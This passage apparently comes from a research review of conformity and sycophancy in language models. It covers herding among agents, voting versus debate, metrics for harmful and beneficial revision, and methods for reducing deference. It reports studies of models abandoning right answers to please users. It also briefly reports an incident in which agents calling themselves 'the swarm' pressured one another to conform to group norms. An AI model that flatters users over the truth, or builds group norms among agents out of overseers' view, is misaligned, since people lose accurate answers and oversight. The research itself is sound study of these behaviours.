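| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later ones almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' appeal without counts hardly mattered (0.12). The models' high figures for early choosers are probably due partly to agents having similar tastes. Even without counts, the models recommended a narrower range of songs than people downloaded, so any 30 agents' choices would predict the rest fairly well.

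Models that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to be less susceptible. The correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second could be due to chance. The reasoning models averaged 32.0 on the index, compared with 11.4 for the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. None of the 13 models is among today's strongest, which may be less susceptible still.

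Cascades among people tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices matched the songs' appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the models, some worlds improved and others got worse, with an average change close to zero under strong influence. Better models copied less but did not reliably correct themselves either. A longer run might have given a different result.

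Hashemi and colleagues point out that the comparison with people is only qualitative. People listened to songs instead of reading lyrics, and the songs were different. They also chose how many to try, and downloaded songs for themselves instead of recommending them. A person who has heard a song may have a firmer opinion of it than an agent that has read 150 words of lyrics. The comparisons between models are more reliable because all 13 did the same task.

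An agent that has to pick four songs from 48 titles can also reasonably use the counts. But the counts come to reflect early luck, and later agents can't tell how much of a song's lead comes from copying. The same could happen when one agent shortlists documents or job candidates for the next.

Agents may pass on norms as well as answers. A mid-2026 incident involved OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the evaluator METR reported on it in August. According to Soffer and colleagues, investigators found that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and were under strong pressure to conform to the group's emerging norms.

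### Keeping judgments separate

The simplest protection is to collect every answer before revealing any. The workflow must then save and count those first answers, because an agent can still change its answer after seeing the others. When Gong and colleagues let the second model answer before it saw the message, wrong messages did as much harm as they did without that step.

Saving an agent's original answer beforehand is far easier than trying to recover it later. In *Silent Dissent*, a coordinator told an agent which letter to report, and the researchers tried to read the agent's own choice from its internal activations. Their method ranked that choice first in none of 1,000 cases.

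Agents should also pass on their own judgment before adjusting it to fit the others'. "Three said Russia and two said France before reading one another's answers, and all five said Russia afterwards" is much more informative than "all five said Russia." *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) tested groups in which each agent had some documents that only it had found, so most agents couldn't reach the right answer alone. In such a group, an agent that hides its disagreement may also be hiding a document the others need to reach the right answer.

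Reporting probabilities can also help. In the photograph example, the third assistant says "real" whatever it sees. If it instead gave the probability that the photograph is real, it would say 89% when the photograph looked real to it and 67% when it looked fake, so the next assistant could tell how the photograph had looked to it. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains that groups can learn the truth when choices are fine-grained enough to reflect small differences in belief. This works less well when the stated probabilities are unreliable, as a model's confidence often is.

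An agent that receives another agent's reasons can check them, but it may not. Gong and colleagues changed only the stated conclusion of some messages and left the rest of the reasoning intact. In four of nine tests, this reliably changed the receiving model's answers. Telling the model exactly where the message had gone wrong helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help. A reviewing agent should therefore name the specific error, such as "this counts only mainland France," rather than write "be careful with this answer."

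Running totals are best hidden until every agent has answered. If agents need to see a list of options before then, its order should be random, since sorting by popularity increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models that Hashemi and colleagues tested. Agents should also examine more of the options themselves. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the effect of the counts but did not eliminate it.

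Blocking all communication between assistants would go too far. In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but removing a correct one lowered it by 21 to 25. For a filter that removes suspect messages to improve accuracy overall, about 66% of the messages it removed would have to be wrong on the database questions, and about 94% on one set of reading questions.

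### Voting or debate

Once the agents have answered separately, a developer can take a vote or let them discuss their answers. In *multi-agent debate*, agents read one another's replies and answer again, usually for several rounds, before a final vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with debate in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
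|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting also took less compute, since each agent answered only once. But Qwen's result depends on a single task, arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best form of debate 76%. Without that task, Qwen's averages for voting and debate are almost the same, while for Llama voting stays about two points ahead.

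Choi and colleagues explain why debate adds so little by comparing an agent's belief to an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an urn has six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. After hearing from five similar agents, it adds a ball for each of their answers. On average, three of those are right and two are wrong, which makes nine right balls out of fifteen, still 60%. A single debate can move towards or away from the truth by chance, but the average doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

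Agents that debate influence one another, so their mistakes overlap more and a final vote corrects fewer of them. This could explain why a vote after debate can be worse than a vote before it.

The argument assumes that agents can't recognise a right answer when they see one. When Choi and colleagues artificially stopped agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average after five rounds of debate rose from about 71% to 83%. No real system can do that, because it would need to know the answers already. A more practical rule, which had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, also improved debate but didn't beat the plain vote.

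Other researchers have looked for conditions in which debate helps. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the urn argument with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that debate should improve answers on average if agents are more confident when they are right and confident answers carry more weight. Starting with more varied answers also helps, because at least one of them is then more likely to be right.

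*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on questions where a minority has the right answer and a vote would miss it. Suppose a vote is right on 70 questions out of 100, and a minority is right on another 15. If debate corrects the result on a third of those 15, it gains five right answers. But if it also leads to wrong answers on 5% of the 70, it loses three or four, which is most of the gain. Debate can also produce right answers that nobody gave at first.

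In their tests with Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% accuracy and a vote among 20 separate answers averaged 71.6%, with similar computing budgets. Most of the difference again comes from one subject, a set of 60 moral questions on which debate raised accuracy from 30% to 50%. Without those questions, debate's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, gained little from debate, so models may be getting better at recognising good answers.

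On the evidence so far, a vote among separate answers is a better default than debate, at least for small models. Debate is more promising when agents can check one another's claims. In the earlier 2,047 example, a vote would wrongly call the number prime, but in a discussion the five agents in the majority could check the sixth's multiplication.

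## Measuring independence without rewarding stubbornness

A developer choosing a model for a vote, a debate or an ordinary assistant needs to know whether the model can tell good peer answers from bad ones. Many conformity tests, like Asch's experiments, can't show this because the peers in them are always wrong.

### Three models and two groups of peers

Suppose three models each get 70 of 100 questions right alone. The stubborn one never changes its answer. The discerning one gives up 10% of its right answers when peers contradict them and accepts 60% of peers' corrections. The follower gives up 90% and accepts 95%.

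Good peers are wrong on 10 of the 70 questions the models get right, and right on 20 of the other 30. The discerning model loses one right answer and gains 12, so it scores 81. Bad peers are wrong on 40 of the 70 and right on only 5 of the 30. The discerning model then loses four right answers and gains three.

| Model | Right answers kept when peers are wrong | Score with good peers | Score with bad peers |
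|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 100% | 70 | 70 |
| Discerning | 90% | 81 | 69 |
| Follower | 10% | 80 | 39 |

A test with only wrong peers produces the first column of figures, where the stubborn model scores highest. Testing only with good peers is also misleading, because the follower scores one point below the discerning model, which hides the follower's weakness.

The scores come from a simple formula, *R* − *hW* + *bC*. *R* is the number of questions the model gets right alone, *W* is how many of those the peers get wrong, and *C* is how many of the model's mistakes the peers could correct. The other two terms are the rates of harmful and beneficial revision:

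*h* = P(final answer wrong | answer alone right, peers wrong)

*b* = P(final answer right | answer alone wrong, peers right)

Seeing the peers' answers helps when *bC* is larger than *hW*. The discerning model benefits overall if the peers offer more than one correction for every six right answers they contradict, while the follower needs almost one correction for every right answer they contradict. To estimate both rates, Hussain and Nielbo first sort the questions by whether the model gets them right alone.

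Each rate depends on both the ability to tell right advice from wrong, called discrimination, and the general willingness to take advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two for people advised by AI, using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people detect faint signals. The usual measure of discrimination converts *b* and *h* to positions on a bell curve and subtracts *h*'s position from *b*'s. It is about 1.5 for the discerning model and 0.4 for the follower. A model that accepts good and bad advice equally often scores zero, whether it accepts 1% or 99% of it. The average rates with unanimous peers in Qu and colleagues' test give about −0.3, though the two rates come from different questions. More willingness to take advice helps if the adviser is more accurate than the model and can hurt otherwise, so no single level of willingness suits every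 source.

### A direct measure of contrarianism

The formula assumes that a model keeps a right answer when its peers agree with it. A contrarian doesn't, and neither *h* nor *b* will reveal this. A third rate does:

*k* = P(final answer wrong | answer alone right, peers right)

Some models drop right answers whenever someone asks again, so the experimenter should take the rate at which a model drops right answers its peers share and subtract the rate at which it drops right answers when asked again without peer answers. The result is close to Willis and Hollander's *a*, the share of agreements in which a subject switches away, but it counts only right answers, because a model that leaves a wrong answer its peers share may have found its mistake. The peers also shouldn't have a record of being wrong, since that could be a good reason to move away from them.

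Suppose a fourth model never changes its answer when peers disagree, but abandons 20% of the right answers that its peers also give. It ties with the stubborn model on an Asch-style test, because it keeps all its right answers when the peers are wrong. But it scores lower with good peers than with bad ones. Good peers share 60 of its 70 right answers, so it drops 12 and scores 58. Bad peers share 30, so it drops 6 and scores 64.

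Qu and colleagues showed their models six peers who all gave the right answer, but didn't calculate harmful revision in that condition, though their other figures suggest it would have been worth doing. Gemma-2-9B changed 30.6% of its answers there, but only 5.0% of its wrong answers became right. At least a quarter of all its answers must therefore have changed to a wrong one, either from the right answer or from another wrong answer.

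### A graded test with an adviser of known accuracy

Peers also vary in reliability, and a model should weigh their answers accordingly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model does this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, 2,000 questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right.

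They then asked the question again and described an invented adviser, supposedly another language model trained on the same data. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx". Its stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The prompt either showed the model's own first answer or replaced that with "xx" too, which made 36 versions of each question.

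The table shows how often the model's final answer differed from its first. The figure for a silent adviser and a hidden answer is inferred from the average.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Silent | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | almost 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

When the adviser was silent and the model's answer was hidden, the model received no new information, so the 12% of answers that changed did so because of chance and small differences in the prompt. Showing the model its own answer also gave it no new evidence about latitudes, but raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

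The researchers checked whether the model was just copying the answer it saw. On an easy task, choosing the even number out of two, they replaced its visible first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question. They also told it that the visible first answer to a latitude question came from a different model. The effect vanished, and the model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The model seems to have favoured the answer because it was its own.

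Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with that of an ideal observer, who applies Bayes' rule to the model's first confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. When the adviser disagrees, the ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily. These figures are for a hidden first answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches if less confident than | Gemma usually switched if less confident than |
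|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a question with two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip. Gemma still usually switched to such an adviser's answer when its confidence in its own answer was 70%.

Averaged over all accuracies, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far. These averages can exaggerate the error, because the ratio becomes very large when the ideal change is tiny. The difference between the model's confidence and the ideal is easier to interpret. After opposing advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden and 0.086 too high when it was shown. The second error is smaller because two large errors partly cancelled out. Seeing its own answer raised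 the model's confidence, but the model still overreacted to the advice, by a factor of 2.0 once the researchers allowed for that boost.

The ideal observer also treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's, although the prompt says the two were trained on the same data. If their mistakes overlap, agreement is weaker evidence than the benchmark assumes, and 1.095 understates how far the model's response to agreeing advice was from ideal.

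Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both effects. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers shown to it, but the researchers couldn't access its probabilities, so they couldn't compare it with the ideal observer. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

### Newer models

All these models are now old, and the closest newer tests use open-weight models rather than today's strongest systems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds the same attachment in six recent open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

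*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested how closely models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families follow Bayes' rule when a user or a tool such as a calculator suggests an answer. Bayes' rule gives full weight to the odds a model gave an answer before seeing the suggestion. Nine models doing arithmetic gave those odds less weight, as if raising them to a power between 0.20 and 0.65.

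Suppose a model has odds of 16 to 1 on its own answer and consults an adviser who is right 80% of the time. The adviser's opinion is worth a factor of 4, so the odds should rise to 64 to 1 if the adviser agrees and fall to 4 to 1 if the adviser disagrees. If the model first raises its own odds to the power 0.5, it starts from 4 to 1. Agreement then only brings it back to 16 to 1, and disagreement takes it down to even odds. A model that discounts its own view will therefore seem to overreact to disagreement and underreact to agreement, even if it rates the adviser correctly. This may partly explain the imbalance that Kumaran and colleagues found.

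Other results suggest that models aren't oversensitive to all contrary information. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) found that models gave others' opinions too much weight in a legal task where each source was right 55% of the time, and too little in medical and investment tasks where each source was right 67% and 70% of the time, respectively. The topic changed along with the accuracy, so either could explain the difference. *DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning with new facts instead of peer answers. When a new fact called for changing a "yes" to a "no", GPT-5.1 did so only 3.5% of the time.

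### Controls that a test needs

Chance changes are the easiest problem to fix. When Lukassen and colleagues tested judges for bias, they subtracted the changes that also occurred when they repeated a prompt. Before this correction, the typical typed decision model looked steadier than the typical 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven tests, but afterward it did so in only three.

Tests should also attach labels and cues to the better answer in some trials and to the worse answer in others. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to answers, and the typed decision models tended to mark down whichever answer had one. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation, but fell to 41% when the better answer had it. An experimenter who had tried only the first arrangement would have reported an improvement in judgment. Likewise, peers called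 "experts" or "Group Green" should be right as often as they are wrong, and should sometimes swap labels while their answers stay the same.

The prompts should vary the peers' stated accuracy, including a level at which their answers are worthless. They should also vary the number of peers and whether they worked separately, since five answers copied from one source deserve less weight than five independent answers.

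Some peers should give bare answers and others should give reasons, with sound and faulty reasons similar in length and confidence. Kawada and Kellis also ask the model separately whether the suggested answer is valid, which is a useful addition. On one kind of logic puzzle, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when someone suggested it. These models could recognise the mistake but failed to use that ability when answering.

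The questions should range from easy to hard, because the same kind of advice can help a model on a hard question and hurt it on an easier one. Kawada and Kellis gave models arithmetic problems along with wrong suggestions that were close to the right answer. The suggestions raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems the models could almost never solve alone, but lowered it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they could usually solve.

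Finally, the experimenter should run the test both with and without showing the model its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues' results differ so much between the two conditions that a developer could make a model look firm or pliable just by choosing one.

### Questions without a right answer

On questions such as the phone ban or the kitten's name, a test can still measure how far an answer moves. If the answer is a number, such as a rating of how acceptable an action is, the test can use the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the revision covers. A model that moves from 30 to 40 after reading that others said 70 has a weight of 0.25. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making forecasts gave a human expert's advice an average weight of 0.44. The calculation cut off values below 0 and above 1, which is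 reasonable for that purpose, but a test for contrarianism should keep the negative values because they are the moves away from the advice.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) check a model's moral judgments against its own probabilities. They ask the model how likely it is that an action is acceptable, and how likely some further fact would be if the action were acceptable and if it weren't. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give that the action is acceptable after learning the fact. They compare this with what the model actually says when the prompt contains no one's opinion, when it contains a named third party's opinion, and when the same opinion comes from the user.

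Across three kinds of task, one of them moral, a third party's opinion multiplied GPT-4o-mini's odds of agreeing with it by about 1.4 on average, and attributing the opinion to the user added little. For the small Llama 3.2 3B, a third party's opinion made almost no difference, but the user's multiplied the odds by about 1.9. The larger effect of the user's opinion is a good sign of sycophancy, since only the opinion's holder changed.

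The measure has limits as a test of independence. The Bayesian target accounts for the new fact but not for anyone's opinion, so a model that gives any weight to a thoughtful third party's opinion will deviate from it. A model with appalling moral views can also be perfectly consistent. For polls, the phone-ban test in which the majority flips is more informative, because it separates what parents think from whether the ban is fair. To detect contrarianism in that test, the experimenter can count how often a model abandons a verdict, right or wrong, after learning that most people share it.

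For arbitrary choices, success depends on the goal. The experimenter can show a model the same peer choices and ask it to match them, to differ from them, or just to choose. The first two versions are easy to score. In the third, a shift towards the peers shows conformity, but it does no harm unless someone needs separate opinions. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), for example, models leaned towards a currency that people had chosen, although the people's choice was confounded with the size of the sum on offer and so gave no reason to prefer the currency.

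### Judging a change by the evidence or by the result

A well-reasoned change can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the earlier example, the assistant should switch when five independent sources contradict it, but in about one such case in twenty its original answer was right, and the test will record a harmful revision. The test will also sometimes credit a model that follows a coin toss with a beneficial revision.

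Atwell and colleagues describe a related case. Suppose a model's own probabilities imply that it should be 67% sure an action is acceptable, but it says 50%. If the user then says "I believe it's acceptable" and the model moves to 65%, its error shrinks even though it was only agreeing with the user. They call this being right for the wrong reason. They found that sycophancy usually reduced error when a model had moved too little in response to evidence, and usually increased it when the model had moved too far.

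Over many questions, luck matters less and results become a fair guide, but only if the prompt describes the peers truthfully. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, the questions were hard enough that the models got about three quarters right, so an adviser who disagreed every time was right on only about a quarter, even if the prompt put the adviser's accuracy at 90%. A model that sensibly relied on that figure would have lost many right answers. The fair way to judge it was to compare it with an ideal observer that relied on the same figure.

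But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that that kind of comparison needs numbers that ordinary conversations rarely supply. Someone has to decide how reliable "a friend who knows geography" is before saying how far a model should shift toward the friend's answer. The benchmark should also use only what the model could know. An experimenter may know that five votes came from one model run five times. If this isn't in the prompt, the model can't be expected to count them as only 1.3 votes, though it shouldn't assume they are independent either.

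A practical test can use both standards. The experimenter puts real answers from other models in the prompt, along with their measured accuracy, and scores the model's final answers for correctness. In a separate set of questions with invented peers, the experimenter changes one detail and checks whether the model responds in the right direction and by about the right amount.

Scoring confidence as well as answers catches changes that revision rates miss. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. When five similar models disagree with the assistant, its confidence should fall from 80% to 56%, but its answer stays the same, so the drop affects neither revision rate. If the assistant is right in 56% of such cases, its average score is 0.30 when it says 80% and 0.25 when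 it says 56%. A stubborn model that keeps both its answer and its 80% confidence therefore gets a worse average score, even on questions where keeping the answer was the best choice.

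## Why reducing deference also reduces useful correction

Developers can try to make a model defer less by telling it to stand firm, training it to do so, or altering the parts of it that seem to cause deference. Three studies from August to October 2026 tested such methods with both correct and incorrect sources. Most of the methods that reduced how often models were misled also reduced how often they accepted valid corrections.

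### Users, professors and textbooks

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that sycophancy on factual questions is mostly a case of revising an answer when the prompt contains new information, which is a more general and often useful behavior. People often explain sycophancy instead as an attempt to please the user. The researchers gave hard multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and kept the questions each model got right. They then added a sentence supporting a wrong option and varied who had supposedly said it.

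The models followed false claims from every kind of source. They followed the user more often than a friend or a stranger, but less often than an apparently credible source such as a textbook or several experts who agreed. An answer from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models gave nearly as much weight to a user's report of what the tool had returned. Models also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 50% or 20%. When the user backed one wrong option and a more credible source backed another, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option.

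These models therefore respond to information about reliability. But the sources in this part of the study were always wrong, so the results can't show whether the models gave that information the right weight.

To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them in some prompts that the user would see the answer and could reply, and in others that only a grader checking the facts would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. The researchers also checked that the models understood the difference, partly with a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the model's reply.

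This looks more like informational than normative influence. But both versions told the model that only correctness counted, which may have reduced any effect of the audience. Preference training could also have left the model with a tendency to agree with users even when no user is watching.

The researchers then added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the right answers, so that half of all suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion far less often than Sonnet 5 (21% of the time, compared with 78%), but it also adopted far fewer suggestions from a credible source (27%, compared with 98%).

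A model that accepted every correction and rejected every false claim would score 50%. At 98%, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' false claims, though following a source that seems reliable can be sensible even when it is wrong. At 27%, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the credible sources' corrections.

Opus 5 may hold its first answers more firmly, so comparing two models doesn't show what happens when a developer tries to change one. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested two instructions against sycophancy in each model's prompt. One was to avoid being "overly agreeable", and the other was to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. Both mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources. In the four frontier models, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in deference to credible sources had a correlation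 of 0.87.

The instructions could also make small models less accurate on questions where nobody had suggested an answer. The first instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on such questions from MMLU from 57.0% to 35.9%.

### Six ways to resist a group

Hussain and Nielbo measured the same trade-off with peers instead of users. They tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone and then saw the same answer from four peers. When the peers were wrong, models that had answered correctly switched to the peers' answer 22.8% of the time on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

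The researchers call the share of right answers that a model keeps against wrong peers its *resistance*, and the share of its mistakes that it corrects when peers are right its *receptivity*. They tried six ways of raising resistance:

- Devil's Advocate has one of the four peers give a different wrong answer.
- Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
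- Empowered Persona tells it that it is a confident, independent expert.
- Reflection asks it to reconsider the question on its merits.
- Anchored Reconsideration tells it to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right.
- Reasoning First asks it to work through the question step by step before answering.

The table shows how each method changed the two rates, in percentage points.

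| Method | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning First | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

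The first five methods and the unmodified prompt lie close to a single downward-sloping line on a graph of resistance against receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo call this line a frontier. Six points are few for fitting a line, but the slope was also downward in 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU and in all 23 on the other two tests. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to improve both rates, but it fell on the line with the others.

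Reflection raised resistance most on MMLU, but it lowered receptivity by almost two points for each point of resistance gained. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if peers contradict the model's right answers about twice as often as they offer corrections.

The first five methods made the models less willing to take advice but hardly changed how well they told good advice from bad. Signal detection theory's measure of discrimination, calculated from the average MMLU rates, is 0.91 with the unmodified prompt and between 0.80 and 0.94 with these methods.

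Devil's Advocate probably failed because its dissenter was wrong too. In a separate test, one peer with the right answer among three wrong ones reduced conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. The dissenter seems to have helped by supplying the right answer rather than by breaking up the group's agreement.

Reasoning First improved both resistance and receptivity only on questions that the models could work out by reasoning. On 20 MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%, which increased the discrimination measure from 0.87 to 1.37. On the 37 subjects that mostly test memory, neither rate reliably changed. The researchers sorted the subjects after noticing the pattern, which could have biased the result, but a rater who knew only their criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

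GPQA also has questions that can be worked out, but the models answered only 37% of them correctly on their own. Reasoning that usually leads to a wrong answer is a poor check on other answers. On GPQA, Reasoning First behaved like the other methods.

Part of the trade-off therefore comes from the task. If four peers answer a question about an obscure date without giving reasons, their votes look the same whether they are right or wrong. The model's only other clue is its initial confidence, and no instruction can supply more evidence. Hussain and Nielbo expect that a search tool could provide that evidence, but they haven't tested this.

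### Training a model to stand firm

When the prompt does contain evidence, a model should be able to resist pressure and still accept corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured these two abilities separately in four small open-weight models. When a model answered correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim.

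Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up an average of 70.5% of its right answers under pressure across four sets of questions. It corrected 60.7% of its mistakes when the evidence came as a reference note and 53.9% when the user presented the same text as an opinion.

The researchers then used preference training to teach the models to keep right answers under pressure. On EX-FEVER, where models judge whether a claim is true, this cut how often Llama-3.1-8B gave up a right answer by 32.9 percentage points. But it cut how often the model accepted corrections by even more, 53.7 points when they came as reference notes and 48.9 points when the notes were in the user's voice.

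Training models to resist pressure made them yield less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 they also became worse at updating in response to useful corrections. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and places. It yielded 41.9 points less and updated about 10 points more.

All four failures came from Qwen3-8B, which yielded only 17.1% of the time before it was trained to resist pressure. After the training, it yielded more often on every set of questions.

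Training only on evidence could cause the opposite problem, making a model yield more as well as update more. On AQuA, a set of mathematics problems, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's updating from reference notes by 15.0 points, but also raised its yielding by 11.7 points. Training on both kinds of example worked better. On EX-FEVER, it reduced yielding by 26.4 points and increased updating by 0.9 points with reference notes and 9.7 points with the user's notes. It improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations. In the other seven, three of which involved Qwen3-8B, at least one measure improved and another got worse.

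The evidence in these tests always supported the right answer, so a model that believed any official-looking note would have earned a high score for updating. A harder test would include some false or irrelevant notes.

### Shared parts inside the model

To find out why the behaviours change together, Shapira and colleagues used *pruning*, which sets chosen weights to zero so they no longer affect the model's output. They collected 512 prompts on which a model had given in to a user. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become without it. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers. Of the rest, they removed the 1,000 with the largest estimated effect, a tiny fraction of the model's billions of weights. None of the examples mentioned an expert, a textbook or any other outside source.

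After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to users on 37.5% of new questions, down from 57.4%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. Removing 1,000 random weights similar in size and location to the pruned ones had no effect. Pruning didn't consistently reduce flattery or excessive validation, so those forms of sycophancy may have other causes.

The pruned models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The researchers measured how much each claim raised the log odds of the answer it supported. The table shows how much of that effect pruning removed.

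| Claim in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| False claim from the user | 35% | 42% |
| False claim from a reliable source | 40% | 36% |
| Correction from the user | 50% | 30% |
| Correction from a reliable source | 53% | 25% |

After pruning, corrections lost more of their influence than false claims did in Llama, but in Qwen false claims lost slightly more, which is the better result.

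The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen had also been chosen for sycophancy. Two sycophancy selections made from different examples shared about 85% of their weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the overlap between the two behaviours was substantial but far from complete. When the researchers used plain factual questions, only about 1% of the weights matched, which suggests that the overlap isn't just weights used for answering questions in general.

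Ma and colleagues found even more overlap between the *neurons*, or small processing units, most involved in yielding and those most involved in updating. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for each behaviour were the same, depending on the model. The average changes in activations also had similar directions, scoring 0.40 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

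These figures may exaggerate how much the behaviours have in common. The researchers compared each behaviour with a conversation that had no second message, so some of the similarity may reflect only that the user had written again. Using a neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer again," as the baseline would remove that effect.

Another experiment used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. To separate yielding from updating, the researchers removed the part that the yielding and updating directions shared. This raised the number of settings that improved both measures of updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting cut yielding by 9.4 points and raised updating by 4.5 points with reference notes and 1.5 points with the user's notes. The test had only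 about 120 questions, so the 1.5-point gain amounts to a single answer.

### One mechanism or crude methods?

These results may mean that a single mechanism lets claims in the prompt change a model's answer, whoever makes them. If so, weakening it would reduce both harmful and beneficial revisions, and a developer could only choose how much of each to accept. This would explain why instructions about users' claims also affect how the model treats experts' claims, and why weights chosen for their role in sycophancy also matter for its response to corrections.

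Another reading is that the methods were too crude. An instruction to stand firm doesn't specify when a model should change its answer. If keeping the answer is correct in every training example, a model that never changes its answer is rewarded as much as one that weighs the evidence. On this view, the models could learn to tell good evidence from bad but hadn't been trained to do so.

Some studies of model internals support this second reading. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations when they agreed with a user's false claim and when they agreed with a true one. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (a similarity of about 0.99) and almost unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Steering along one direction changed that kind of agreement and left the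 other nearly unchanged. But the models could already answer all the questions correctly, so agreeing with a true claim never required them to correct a mistake. The result shows that a model can separate true claims from false ones when it is able to check them, which is easier than judging a source on a question it can't answer.

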